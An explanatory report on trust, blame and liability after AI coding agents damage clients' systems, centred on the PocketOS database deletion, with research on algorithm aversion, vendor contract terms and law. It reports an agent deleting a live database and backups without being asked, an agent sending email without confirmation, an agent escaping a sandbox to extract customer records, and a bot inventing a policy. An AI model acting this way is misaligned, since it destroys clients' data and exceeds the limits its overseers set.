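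Dishonesty can make buyers doubt a supplier's competence, because a buyer who catches a supplier cheating may suspect that it couldn't do the work. A vendor that misdescribes an incident to protect its reputation for honesty may therefore damage its reputation for engineering as well.

### Which relationships lose less trust

The same experiments tested whether how two firms manage their relationship protects trust after a breach. In the first two studies, the scenario described heavy or light reliance on the contract, and heavy or light reliance on relational norms such as sharing information freely. In Study 3, the managers answered questions about how they actually dealt with their supplier.

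Strong relational norms reduced the loss of trust after a competence violation. In Study 1, participants with strong norms lost 1.00 point less integrity trust and 0.86 points less competence trust than those with weak norms, which are large differences given average losses of 1.19 and 1.88. In Study 2 the differences were 0.58 and 0.60. Among the managers, stronger norms went with a smaller loss of competence trust, but the main analysis found no reliable effect on integrity trust. Two alternative analyses did find an effect, though one was marginal. Contracts made no reliable difference to trust after a competence violation in any of the studies.

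After an integrity violation, relational norms did not reliably protect trust. Eckerd and colleagues had expected them to make the loss worse, because dishonesty from a close partner would feel like a betrayal, but the results didn't show that either. Contracts helped only among the procurement managers, for whom heavier reliance on contracts was associated with smaller losses of both kinds of trust. Study 1 showed a hint of the same effect on competence trust, but it fell short of the usual standard of statistical significance. Study 2 showed no such effect.

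One explanation is that procurement managers appreciate what a contract can do, while online workers, who have rarely had to enforce one, don't. Another is that the managers' contracts weren't assigned at random, and companies with thorough contracts differ in other ways, such as by choosing their suppliers more carefully. Eckerd and colleagues tested for this kind of bias and concluded that their analysis was sound, but the finding rests on 106 managers in one study. The evidence that relational norms help after a competence violation is much stronger.

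A small client that subscribed online has hardly any shared norms with the vendor to soften the loss of trust. If the vendor's agent deletes something by mistake, that client is likely to be less patient than a large client whose engineers talk to the vendor's engineers every week. Even the large client would probably not be patient with a false claim about the safeguards.

Softening the loss of trust also doesn't always serve the client. Eckerd and colleagues point out that losing trust can be a reasonable response to a breach, and that a form of governance which prevents that loss may hide a real problem from the buyer. A client that likes its vendor's engineers could forgive a deletion that should have made it check the agent's permissions.

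### Does software lose trust faster than a person?

All the offenders in the supplier studies were firms staffed by people. Research on algorithms suggests that software might fare worse. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) had participants watch a human, a statistical model, both or neither make forecasts, then choose whether to rely on the human or the model for later forecasts. People lost confidence faster in a model than in a human who made the same mistake, so those who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it, even when they had also seen it beat the human.

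*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2020) reports that people were less tolerant of a model's small mistakes than of a human's larger ones, even when they had expected both to err. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) cites a 2021 study by Renier and colleagues in which trust in algorithms fell faster after errors, regardless of the context or the error's severity.

Researchers don't agree on why an error reduces trust in an algorithm more than trust in a human. One theory is that people expect a machine to be nearly perfect, so any error shocks them. An older theory is almost the reverse: people assume a formula must sometimes be wrong but believe a human could in principle get everything right. Berger and colleagues found an exception, cited in *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023). Reliance on an algorithm did not fall more than reliance on a human if the algorithm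 could learn. This suggests a client may be more forgiving of an agent if the client believes the next version will not repeat the error.

Newer work casts doubt on whether people dislike algorithms in general:

- *Not all AI is created equal* (2025) pooled 440 results from 76,142 participants over two decades. It found an average aversion of 0.21 standard deviations, which is small. The resistance varied with context, was changing rapidly, and often came from the way researchers had studied it.
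- Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, had participants evaluate answers to economic questions, with varying information about whether a human or an algorithm had written them. They did not systematically favour the human answers.
- *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy at West Point with the general public. In both groups the rate of rejecting correct advice from an AI was about 45%, and this was more common than accepting wrong advice. But people who reject advice may simply be confident in their own first answer.

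Irlenbusch (2026), in *Human Trust in AI*, reviewed economic experiments from 2020 to 2026 and concluded that people neither generally avoid algorithms nor generally prefer them. They underuse some good systems and rely too much on some bad ones.

Most of this newer evidence is about whether people accept an AI's help, rather than how they react after it fails them, so it doesn't overturn the 2015 result about errors. A client that has already installed an agent has also moved past general reluctance to use one.

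A forecasting model also only gives advice. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* summarises a meta-analysis that separates bystanders, who evaluate advice without acting on it, from people who must decide whether to follow it. The preference for human advice was strong among those who had to decide. Participants in scenario studies are mostly bystanders, so their answers may understate how strongly a client reacts when deciding whether to let the agent keep its password.

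### Trust in the same agent's other work

A small study with a working agent suggests the damage can stay within one kind of task. In *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), 20 computer science students completed five everyday tasks with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can read files, run commands and send messages. One task was to draft and send an email to a professor, and the agent sent it without showing a preview.

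On a five-point scale, the students' trust averaged 3.10 for the email and between 3.80 and 3.95 for the other four tasks. How much they wanted the agent to ask before acting averaged 4.65 for the email and below 3 for each of the other tasks. All 20 named the missing confirmation as a concern, although most thought the email itself was adequate or good. One student admitted telling the agent to send the email but still thought it should have waited.

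The size of the stakes doesn't explain the result. The students also had the agent check which file to submit as a final assignment, where an error could have hurt their grade, and their trust on that task was 3.80. They could look at the file before handing it in, whereas the email had already reached somebody else. Pochampally and colleagues think the combination of an irreversible action and an outside recipient explains the difference, but the two tasks also differed in other ways, and the study can't separate their effects.

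If the students did the jobs in the order listed, three of the four higher ratings came after the email. In that case, they had already seen the agent act without checking but still trusted it as much as before to compare internship offers. A client might likewise stop letting an agent change the database but keep using it to write code.

This evidence is limited because the students were individuals working with synthetic documents and a test account, and nothing went wrong with the email. They had also been asked to have it sent, so the agent overstepped their expectations without doing anything they had forbidden. An agent that destroyed their coursework might have lost their trust for every task.

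### Trust in other AI products

The booking firm could also conclude that AI agents in general are unsafe, and other vendors would then lose business because of one vendor's overstep. Longoni and colleagues tested this kind of generalisation in 13 preregistered studies (3,724 participants), most of them about government services.

In the first study, participants read a news article about a disabled woman in Arkansas whose care fell from 56 hours a week to 32. Some read that an algorithm had made the decision, and others that a person had. They then rated, on a seven-point scale, how likely another algorithm or another person was to make wrong calculations in Kentucky. The average was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person. The gap was about the same in a nationally representative sample and among people who worked or had trained in technology.

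Longoni and colleagues attribute the gap to how alike people think the members of a group are. Participants rated algorithms as more similar to one another than people are (5.60 against 4.46), and this difference statistically accounted for the tendency to generalise. Knowing more about AI didn't reduce it.

The main studies had no comparison group that read about no failure, so part of the gap between algorithms and people could come from an existing belief that algorithms make more mistakes. A later study provides evidence against this. Some participants read a note saying that states buy their algorithms from different contractors and that these have very little in common. With the note, the estimate for the second algorithm fell from 5.28 to 4.64, close to the 4.45 for a person. But the note came close to telling participants what to answer, and a client may be less willing to believe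 such a claim from a rival vendor that wants its business.

Human oversight also removed the gap. When participants read that the second algorithm would only make a first calculation and a person would decide, their estimate was 4.30, compared with 5.39 for an algorithm deciding alone. A rival vendor might therefore reassure a worried client by having an employee approve each deletion, though this would take staff time.

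*The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024) did include a comparison group without a breach. In the breach version, an assistant acts in bad faith, deliberately downloading malicious software at work to have an excuse for falling behind. In the comparison version, it downloads ordinary software by the usual procedure. Participants then rated how likely the assistant, and others like it, were to behave immorally.

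In the first experiment, with 720 people, the chatbot's sabotage raised the rating for chatbot assistants in general from 2.74 to 3.93 on a seven-point scale. A human assistant's sabotage raised the rating for human assistants from 2.67 to 3.49. The difference between the increases was not statistically significant, which conflicts with Longoni and colleagues' finding that people generalize more from one algorithm's failure to other algorithms than from one person's failure to other people.

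The second experiment, with 684 people, named the assistant Ezal and asked about AIs in general or humans in general. The AI's sabotage still raised the rating for all AIs, from 2.51 to 3.61, but the human's sabotage left the rating for humanity practically unchanged. Manoli and colleagues call this a double standard. The comparison is rather lopsided, since everyone is human and has met thousands of other humans. The first experiment, in which the two groups suffered about equally, is closer to a client's choice between an agent and a contractor.

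The damage spread only partially in both experiments. The rating for chatbot assistants rose about 63% as much as the rating for the guilty chatbot, and the rating for all AIs rose about 39% as much as Ezal's. Participants judged the offender more harshly than others of its kind, even after deliberate sabotage.

### Trust in other companies

The damage may spread to other vendors more when clients blame the AI agent than when they blame the company that sold it. In a further study, Longoni and colleagues described the same error in unemployment benefits as the work of an algorithm, a person or a brand. Participants then estimated the chance that another algorithm, person or brand would fail. The estimate was 5.14 for another algorithm, 4.46 for another person and 4.21 for another brand. If clients react to these incidents in the same way, describing one as "an AI agent deleted a database"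 will hurt the vendor's competitors more than describing it as "this company's product deleted a database". A vendor in trouble has an incentive to use the first description, while its competitors have an incentive to insist on the second.

Organisations that merely use AI can also lose trust when another organisation's AI fails. Longoni and colleagues had participants read about one police department's failure in trying to prevent child abuse, then rate their trust in a different department that used the same kind of decision-maker. Average trust was 2.52 out of 7 when both departments used an algorithm and 4.02 when both used a person. A physiotherapy clinic that reads about the booking firm's lost appointments might likewise distrust another booking company because it also uses an agent. But the police example involves far more serious harm, and participants had never dealt with the second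 department, whereas a clinic might have used its booking company for years.

Longoni and colleagues thought it was often unwarranted to generalise from one government algorithm to another, because agencies build their own systems or buy them from different contractors. This reasoning applies less well to agents, since competing vendors may use the same language model. If the booking firm's vendor and that vendor's closest rival share a model, a deletion by one agent is some evidence about the other, though not conclusive, because each vendor also chooses the software around the model and decides what the agent may touch. In the controlled test by Zhang and colleagues, the worst combination of model and software overstepped more than twice as often as the best, a difference that a client ignores if it avoids every agent after one deletion.

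## Whom does the client blame?

If the booking firm lost its database, it could blame the agent, the vendor, the model's developer, the infrastructure host or its own engineer. In April 2026 PocketOS, a small software company, lost its live database in much the same way, and its founder publicly blamed two of his suppliers.

### Nine seconds

PocketOS sells software that rental businesses, including car-rental firms, use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. Its developers used Cursor, a coding agent from Anysphere, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Railway, an infrastructure host, stored PocketOS's data. PocketOS was therefore the client and Anysphere the vendor.

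The AI Incident Database's *Cursor* page dates the deletion to 24 April. Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, described it the next day on X, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it found a credential that didn't match. By Crane's account, it tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway. This required an API token, a string of characters that lets a program send commands to a service, and the agent found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, and Crane says he didn't know it could also delete volumes.

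A single command from the agent deleted the volume that held the live database in nine seconds. It also deleted the backups, because Railway kept them in the same volume. The newest copy Crane could restore was three months old.

On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect their rental cars, and the rental firms had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Some of PocketOS's newest customers were missing from the restored database, but the payment system was still billing them.

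Crane wrote that more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data. Farrant, in *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds*, describes an outage of more than 30 hours, but by the time Crane published his post, PocketOS had loaded the old backup and its customers were working again, with large gaps in their records.

Crane announced on Monday that Railway had recovered the data. According to The Deep Dive's *An AI Coding Agent Deleted a Startup's Entire Database in 9 Seconds*, Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, stepped in on Sunday evening and restored it from disaster backups within an hour. The article says a three-month gap remained, but Railway says the customer got everything back. The Deep Dive may have confused Railway's recovery with Crane's earlier restoration from an old backup, which left the same gap.

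If the article is right about the hour, the data was recoverable all along, and Railway's slow response caused much of the rental firms' lost weekend.

### The confession

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume. It replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment, without checking this or reading Railway's documentation. "I violated every principle I was given," it wrote, and it quoted a rule against running "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user asked for them. Git tracks versions of code, so deleting a database volume violated the rule's purpose but not its wording. The deletion was an overstep in any case, because nobody had asked the agent to delete anything.

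Crane presented the reply as testimony. In a FreeBSD forum thread also titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, one commenter objected that a text-predicting model can't confess, any more than a tarot deck can. Another thought the word was acceptable shorthand. The reply is no more reliable as an explanation of what caused the command than the Replit agent's remark about panic. But the main facts don't depend on the reply, because Crane published the command itself and Railway confirmed it.

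### What Crane blamed, and what the companies answered

Crane's complaint against Cursor was mostly about honesty. Cursor's documentation advertised "Destructive Guardrails" that could stop an agent from altering or destroying live systems. He pointed to a December 2025 case in which an agent deleted files after the user had typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING", and a Cursor employee acknowledged a critical bug. An earlier failure makes the cause look persistent, which in Tomlinson and Mayer's account should damage trust in the vendor more. This one also suggests that Cursor knew its safeguards could fail while it was advertising them. But the December bug affected one mode of the product, and Crane didn't show that the same fault caused his loss.

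Crane called Railway's failures "arguably worse" because they were built into its service and affected every customer. Railway's API, which programs use to send it commands, deleted live data without asking for confirmation. Railway also used the term backups for copies stored in the same volume as the original data. Crane added that Railway's tokens gave whoever held them unlimited power, and that the day before the deletion, the company had promoted a way to connect AI agents to its service.

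Railway's reply, Mahmoud Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, conceded that until that week, deletions sent through the API had taken effect at once, although customers who deleted something on Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it. Railway had now extended the delay to the API. Abdelwahab disagreed with Crane about tokens, pointing out that Railway did offer tokens limited to one workspace or project and that PocketOS had used the broadest kind. But he admitted that the process for creating a token "didn't make it obvious which one to pick". None of the three kinds he listed was limited to a single type of operation, such as changing domains, which is what Crane had needed.

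Abdelwahab also partly blamed the agent. He wrote that nobody had told it to delete a database and that an agent's interpretation of a task can drift. He recommended Railway's own agent and its new connection for AI tools as safer alternatives, so his explanation also advertised Railway's products.

Crane said he would write separately about whether the model was at fault. Neither Cursor nor Anthropic had commented publicly when The Deep Dive published its article, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) also found no statement from either company. On 25 April, Crane said he was appalled by Railway's response and suggested that readers reconsider their choice of host. In a post on 27 April, reproduced in the Tom's Hardware report, he thanked God for the recovery and wrote that he had always "LOVED" Railway's tools. Recovering the data seems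 to have changed his tone more than any new information about the cause did.

### What critics said PocketOS should have done

Crane also opened a discussion on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, under the title *An AI agent deleted our production database. The agent's confession is below*. One commenter wrote that most such stories result from negligence, because somebody gave an agent too many privileges. The commenter considered written instructions to a model only an administrative control, and argued that any failure engineering doesn't prevent will happen eventually. Crane had made nearly the same point in his post, where he demanded limits in the token system and the API instead of in a paragraph of text. He and the commenter mainly disagreed about who should have built those limits.

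Readers who commented on Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* (2026) also criticized PocketOS. One wrote that a company is responsible for its own data and backups whatever its suppliers do. Another blamed PocketOS first but thought Railway looked untrustworthy too. The Daily WTF's *Empty Pockets* described the poorly supervised agent as only one part of the disaster.

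Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Wipe your own code now with agentic AI* attributes the loss partly to a decision to give the agent access to production code. According to Crane, nobody at PocketOS made that decision, because the agent was working in staging and found the token itself. But PocketOS had left the token where the agent could read it, as Crane admitted in a reply quoted in PC Gamer's *Here we go again*: "Our mistake was having a production key on our computer."

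In the same reply, he asked whether a driver who has paid for airbags is at fault if the car turns out to have none. The comparison fits Cursor's advertised guardrails, which a customer can't easily inspect. It fits the backups less well, because PocketOS could have kept a recent copy with another company, and Railway had documented that wiping a volume also deleted that volume's backups.

Crane had reasons to blame something outside his own company. *Users taking the blame?*, a study of service robots, describes a self-serving bias in which people tend to credit their successes to their own qualities and blame their failures on something external, including technology. Crane's first post fits this pattern, with long lists of his suppliers' failures and very little about PocketOS's own. Railway had a similar incentive to blame the agent and the choice of token, yet it confirmed several of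 Crane's charges.

### The firm in the middle

The rental firms had bought a service from PocketOS and had no say in its choice of Cursor or Railway. To them, PocketOS was the supplier that had lost their bookings. A company harmed by its vendor must still answer to its own customers, and what it tells one may hurt it with the other. If PocketOS says that an outside agent deleted its data, that supports a complaint against Cursor, but a rental firm may then ask why an outside agent could reach its bookings at all.

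Crane publicly accused his suppliers. He said he privately "owned" the mistake all weekend with his customers, the rental firms. Nearly everything published about these firms comes from him, so it is hard to know whether this satisfied them or whether any left.

WorkOS, which sells login and access-control software to other companies, faced the same problem in autumn 2026 after an agent got into one of its internal sales tools. WorkOS had no contract with the agent's operator. It published its first bulletin, *October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026), on 2 November, before it knew who was responsible. The bulletin reported the use of an AI-assisted hacking framework and discussed the growth of attacks by agents.

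Four days later, WorkOS's *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026) identified the operator as a security researcher whose agent had escaped from an isolated test environment. The researcher had come forward, and an outside forensics firm had checked the evidence against WorkOS's logs. The agent had obtained customers' contact details and excerpts from their sales calls and support conversations. Bot Mutiny's *WorkOS Says AI Agent Escaped Researcher's Sandbox and Pulled Customer Records* (2026) points out that the bulletin doesn't explain how the agent escaped.

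WorkOS listed four failures of its own instead of putting all the blame on the researcher. The tool was open to the internet, it accepted a predictable credential meant for development, and it didn't limit how fast anyone could extract records. WorkOS's monitoring also missed the first intrusion for five days. The bulletin said that proper controls would have mitigated or prevented the incident. How customers reacted to this explanation is unknown.

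### Do people blame a firm less when a machine made the error?

In *When Algorithms Fail*, Srinivasan and Abi (2021) ran experiments in which a company's error came from either an algorithm or its staff. In one, 157 people read that an electronics retailer had published an offensive fundraising slogan. They could then give part of their 150-cent payment to the charity through the retailer. They gave an average of 20.71 cents if an algorithm had designed the advertisement and 7.84 cents if managers had.

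Another experiment, with 251 people, used a fault in a car's cruise control to examine why people judge a company less harshly when an algorithm is at fault than when its employees are. Participants thought an algorithm less capable than employees of intending and acting (3.65 against 4.87 on a seven-point scale). They also considered it less responsible for the harm (4.53 against 5.11), which partly explained their milder view of the carmaker.

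The advantage was not universal. The table shows average attitudes to the company after the error, with higher numbers more favourable.

| What made the error, or in what task | Algorithm | Person |
|---|---|---|
| Investment program | 4.25 | 3.63 |
| The same program, named Charles | 3.74 | 3.63 |
| Program that selects posts on Twitter | 4.76 | 4.20 |
| The same program, described as machine learning | 4.21 | 4.20 |
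| University admissions, from test scores | 4.46 | 3.99 |
| University admissions, from personality | 3.76 | 4.28 |
| Fashion stylist that works alone | 3.82 | 3.37 |
| Fashion stylist that interacts with the customer | 3.41 | 3.48 |

People were no longer more lenient towards the company for an algorithm's error than for a person's when the program had a human name, was described as able to learn, or interacted with customers. When the task called for subjective judgement, they judged the company more harshly for the algorithm's error. The same happened in a further experiment after the company promised more human supervision (4.13 against 4.63).

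Most coding agents are built with machine learning and talk with their users, and some have human names. A vendor therefore shouldn't expect the leniency that people showed towards the plain investment program. The experiments also predate current agents, and their participants were online workers and students who had lost nothing themselves.

In a study of service robots, *Who gets the blame for service failures?*, Leo and Huh (2020) found that people blamed a robot less than a human employee for the same failure, but blamed the firm more when the robot failed. Ryoo, Jeon and Kim (2024), in *The blame shift*, likewise conclude that firms are held more accountable when a robot fails. In two experiments reported in *May robots be held responsible for service failure and recovery?*, people blamed the firm more when the robot was less human-like, and blaming the firm made them less forgiving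 and less satisfied.

These findings seem to contradict the investment program's advantage, possibly because the comparisons differ. In several of Srinivasan and Abi's experiments, the people at fault were a company's "employees" or "managers", who are hard to distinguish from the company itself. A customer can blame a clumsy waiter, but if the waiter is a robot, the customer can blame only the restaurant. The booking firm's case is more like the restaurant example, since no individual at the vendor typed the command.

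### Where the agent's share of the blame goes

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested a case close to PocketOS's in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*. They asked 199 Americans to act as jurors, each in two of four invented cases. In one of the four, an AI agent deletes business data. The jurors divided the fault between the victim, the person using the system, the company that deployed it and the AI system itself. The researchers then told them that an AI system can't legally be at fault and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three.

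At first, 36% of the jurors blamed the AI system in at least one of their cases. Jurors blamed it in 37% of their answers on the data-loss case and 9.5% of those on a case about a harmful diet plan. One juror assigned 65% of the fault to the agent and none separately to the deploying company, because the company "wasn't directly involved in the deletion". Another pointed out that an agent can delete files only if its deployer's settings allow it.

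Jurors redistributed the AI system's share of the blame in different ways. In a case about a leaked manuscript, three jurors initially assigned 10% to the victim, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI system. One then moved the whole 15% to the deployer. Another raised the other shares in proportion, to 12% for the victim, 47% for the deployer and 41% for the user. The third cut the deployer's share to 30% and raised the victim's to 25% and the user's to 45%.

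Nguyen and colleagues use "leakage" to mean blame that shifts from the AI system to the victim or the user. Leakage occurred in 73% of the answers that had blamed the AI when measured against a rule that the deployer should absorb all of that blame, and in 27% when measured against proportional scaling of the other parties' shares. The 73% therefore includes many jurors who kept the balance between the deployer, the user and the victim roughly as it was.

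In the data-loss case, the victim received 41.2% of the fault on average, less than the roughly 50% the researchers had written the case to suggest. The victim managed the shared server and had ignored two emails recommending backups and labels. PocketOS's critics accused it of similar neglect. PocketOS was both the user and the victim, so any blame shifted from the agent to either one would have fallen on the same company.

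*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) added a developer to stories that had involved only an AI and its user. Participants then rated the user's part lower, but their judgements of the AI were largely unchanged. They held the developer causally responsible even when the AI played the leading role. They also judged a developer who had ignored test results for profit about the same as one who had never run the tests. A client accused of carelessness may therefore defend itself better by blaming the vendor than by blaming the agent.

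### Does blaming the agent protect the vendor?

In the mock-juror study, the agent's share of the blame often didn't pass to the company that deployed it. This offers some support for vendors who hope that saying "the agent acted on its own" will direct a client's anger at the software. But every juror could blame the AI first, and without a comparison group that couldn't, the study can't show whether having that option lowered the company's final share. The jurors were also strangers to the dispute, and none of these experiments asked business buyers to judge a vendor whose agent had damaged their own systems.

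Crane used the agent's written admission against the companies, citing it as proof that Cursor's safeguards had failed. Customers of Anysphere had reacted similarly in April 2025, when an AI support bot called Sam invented a login policy to explain why people were being logged out. This reportedly led to cancelled subscriptions, according to the AI Incident Database's *Anysphere* page. Annoyance at being logged out may have contributed, but customers evidently held the company responsible for the bot's error.

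When a vendor blames an agent, it matters whose agent it was. Railway and WorkOS could each point to an agent that another party had brought in, so part of the cause was outside their control, though both also admitted faults of their own. A vendor that blames its own agent is telling the client that its product has a defect and that it can't reliably control the product.

A client can also lose trust without blaming the vendor much. An agent that unpredictably ignores its limits is a mixed case by Tomlinson and Mayer's criteria, because the vendor may be unable to control the cause, which is nonetheless likely to recur. If the booking firm accepted that nobody at the vendor could have foreseen the deletion, it might not be very angry with the vendor's staff but still refuse to give the agent another password.

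## Who pays for the damage?

A client may recover almost none of a loss, even when it is certain that its vendor caused it. By subscribing, the client accepted the vendor's terms, which vendors write so that clients bear most of the damage. Some laws override such terms, but they mainly protect individuals, not companies.

### The usual terms

Most of the usual terms appear in Anysphere's *Master Services Agreement*, the contract for business customers of its coding agent Cursor. The first is a narrow warranty, in which Anysphere promises that Cursor "will perform substantially in accordance with the Documentation" and promises to make reasonable efforts to keep out malware. It supplies everything else "as is". A client that lost data despite a safeguard described in the documentation, as Jer Crane of PocketOS says he did, could argue that Anysphere broke this warranty. A salesperson's promise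 on a call would be harder to use, because the written agreement replaces all earlier understandings and representations. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, which apply to companies that buy from Anthropic directly, don't include even the documentation warranty.

A client that proves a breach still can't claim for losses the contract excludes. Anysphere excludes loss of data, revenue or profits, whether direct or indirect. That rules out claims for the data an agent destroys when it wipes a database, and for lost revenue, which is often the most expensive consequence. Cognition's *Platform Terms of Service* (2025), which apply to customers who sign up online for its coding agent Devin, also exclude the cost of recovering data.

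A liability cap then limits how much the client can recover for any remaining losses. Anysphere and Anthropic both set it at the fees the client paid in the previous twelve months. The cap also limits the client's liability, but a client is rarely in a position to do this kind of damage to its vendor's systems.

An indemnity is a promise to cover claims that outsiders bring against the other party. Anysphere, Anthropic and Cognition offer indemnities for claims that their products infringe intellectual property, such as copyright, but none of the three extends them to damage done by an agent. If the clinics sued the booking firm over their lost appointments, a vendor with these terms would have no duty to defend the firm or pay what it owed.

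The client also takes on a duty to supervise. Cursor can run the code it writes without waiting for approval, and a customer that switches this on is "solely responsible for any impact resulting from use of this feature". Anysphere, which makes Cursor, lists data loss among the risks. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) make customers responsible for actions that agents take "on your behalf", for setting limits on the agents and for reviewing what they do. Anthropic leaves it to customers to decide when a person should check the output.

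OpenAI's clause doesn't distinguish between an action the client requested and one it forbade. The booking firm could argue that the agent wasn't acting on its behalf when it deleted a database the firm had told it to leave alone. The vendor could reply that the firm should have set a limit the agent couldn't cross.

Anysphere also makes its customers responsible for backing up the data they submit to Cursor. That clause may not cover a database hosted by another company, but the exclusion for lost data would still apply.

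Vendors have become more explicit about these risks. Schneider (2025), in *Cursor details AI limitations and forbids some prompts*, reported that Cursor had added to its terms warnings about errors and misunderstandings and a statement that users bear all the risks of its suggestions. Such warnings make it harder for a client who read the terms to claim later that the vendor hid the danger.

### A $2 million loss

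Suppose a client pays its vendor $120,000 a year, and the vendor's agent deletes a database, which costs the client $2 million. If the contract caps the vendor's liability at one year's fees, the vendor pays at most $120,000 and the client bears at least $1.88 million, or 94% of the loss.

The client may recover less than that, because the exclusions apply as well as the cap. If $300,000 of the loss was the cost of engineers rebuilding the system and $1.7 million was lost revenue, the contract would exclude the revenue and the cap would reduce the remaining $300,000 to $120,000. If the vendor persuaded a court that the rebuilding costs were also part of the data loss, the client would get nothing.

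Anysphere's cap doesn't apply to gross negligence, which is roughly an extreme lack of care, or to wilful misconduct. The exclusion of lost data and revenue has no such exception. On the wording alone, a client that proved gross negligence would recover $300,000 instead of $120,000, but not the full $2 million. Both clauses apply only as far as the law permits, so a court might refuse to enforce the exclusion against a vendor that had behaved badly enough. In what is apparently an older version of OpenAI's *Business terms*, neither the cap nor the exclusion of indirect losses applied to gross negligence, so clients comparing vendors have reason to check both clauses.

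Customers who sign up online generally get less protection. Anysphere's *Terms of Service* cap the company's liability at six months' fees or $100, whichever is greater.

| Terms | Cap | Written exception to the cap for gross negligence |
|---|---|---|
| Anysphere, business agreement | 12 months' fees | Yes |
| Anthropic, commercial terms | 12 months' fees | No |
| Anysphere, online sign-up | 6 months' fees or $100 | No |
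| Cognition, online sign-up (2025) | 6 months' fees | No |

If the booking firm subscribed online and paid $200 a month, a cap of six months' fees would limit its claim to $1,200. A large client can negotiate a higher cap. Under Anysphere's business agreement, the parties can write that cap into a signed order form, which takes precedence over the standard terms.

The vendor may face a similar limit with its own supplier. If it rents its language model on terms like Anthropic's, it can recover no more than a year of the fees it pays the developer, even if the model caused the deletion. A vendor that agreed to cover its client's whole loss would have to pay most of it itself.

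### Whose act is it when software acts?

Contract terms bind only the parties that agreed to them, and the clinics never accepted the vendor's terms. The clinics may ask a court to treat the agent's actions as the booking firm's own.

British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, considered a similar question in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). After a grandmother's death in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that a passenger could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days, but it linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt relied on the chatbot's answer and bought two full-price tickets, and Air Canada refused to refund the difference.

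Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions, and he called the argument remarkable. He held that the chatbot was part of the website and that Air Canada was responsible for everything on it. He found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt had no reason to check one part of the site against another. Air Canada had to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

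Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a lawyer's commentary, describes the decision as an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools. The decision settles little about agents in business systems, because the amount was small, the customer was a consumer, and the chatbot gave wrong information but didn't delete anything. Air Canada also tried to rely on its contract with passengers but never produced the relevant terms, so the tribunal didn't have to decide whether they would have protected the airline.

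Air Canada was held responsible for the chatbot it provided to its customers. By the same reasoning, the booking firm, as the vendor's client, would be responsible to the clinics if an agent on its website misinformed them. Whether the firm could then recover the money from the vendor depends mostly on the vendor's terms.

The California Legislature's *Civil Code section 1714.46* (2026), enacted through Assembly Bill 316, removes one defense in lawsuits over harm allegedly caused by artificial intelligence. A defendant that "developed, modified, or used" the AI can't argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

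Baker Botts, a law firm, calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted". A defendant can still dispute causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable, or present evidence that someone else was at fault. If the booking firm sued its vendor, the vendor could point to the password that opened the live database. The law also covers those who use AI, so the booking firm couldn't defend itself against a claim from the clinics by saying that the agent had acted on its own. The law doesn't mention liability caps, so a vendor can probably still invoke one against a client that agreed to it.

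### Does the new European directive help business clients?

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), counts software as a product and makes its manufacturer liable for damage caused by a defect, without requiring the injured person to prove negligence. It is due to apply to products newly placed on the European market from 9 December 2026. Under some conditions, such as when the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence, a court must presume that the product was defective. A manufacturer also can't use a contract to limit its liability to the injured person, and this includes limitation clauses in consumer terms, as the legal blog Product Law Perspective (2026) notes.

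The directive gives the booking firm no claim for its own loss, because it compensates only natural persons, not companies. It also excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes and data used for professional purposes. A family might have a claim if an agent destroyed its photographs. The firm keeps any rights it has under national contract law, though the vendor's cap may still apply there.

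The directive could even increase a business client's costs. Suppose the booking firm built the vendor's agent into an app for patients, and a defect in the agent injured one of them. As the app's manufacturer, the firm would be liable for the defective component it had integrated. The patient could also claim from the vendor as the component's manufacturer. The vendor couldn't reduce what it owed the patient by blaming the firm's carelessness, although national law might let the two companies divide the cost afterwards. If the vendor is a small enterprise, it can ask the firm to waive any right to recover money from it.

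EU member states must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. Less than four months before the deadline, three of the 27 had done so and twelve had prepared drafts, according to the law firm Reed Smith's survey *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

### Delta and CrowdStrike

The largest dispute over a vendor's software in a client's systems arose from a defective update, not an AI agent. The security company CrowdStrike sent the update for its Falcon software to customers on 19 July 2024. It crashed more than 8 million Windows computers, Stempel reported for Reuters. Delta Air Lines cancelled 7,000 flights. Delta said it lost $550 million in revenue and extra expenses but saved $50 million on fuel, 2LT International News reports.

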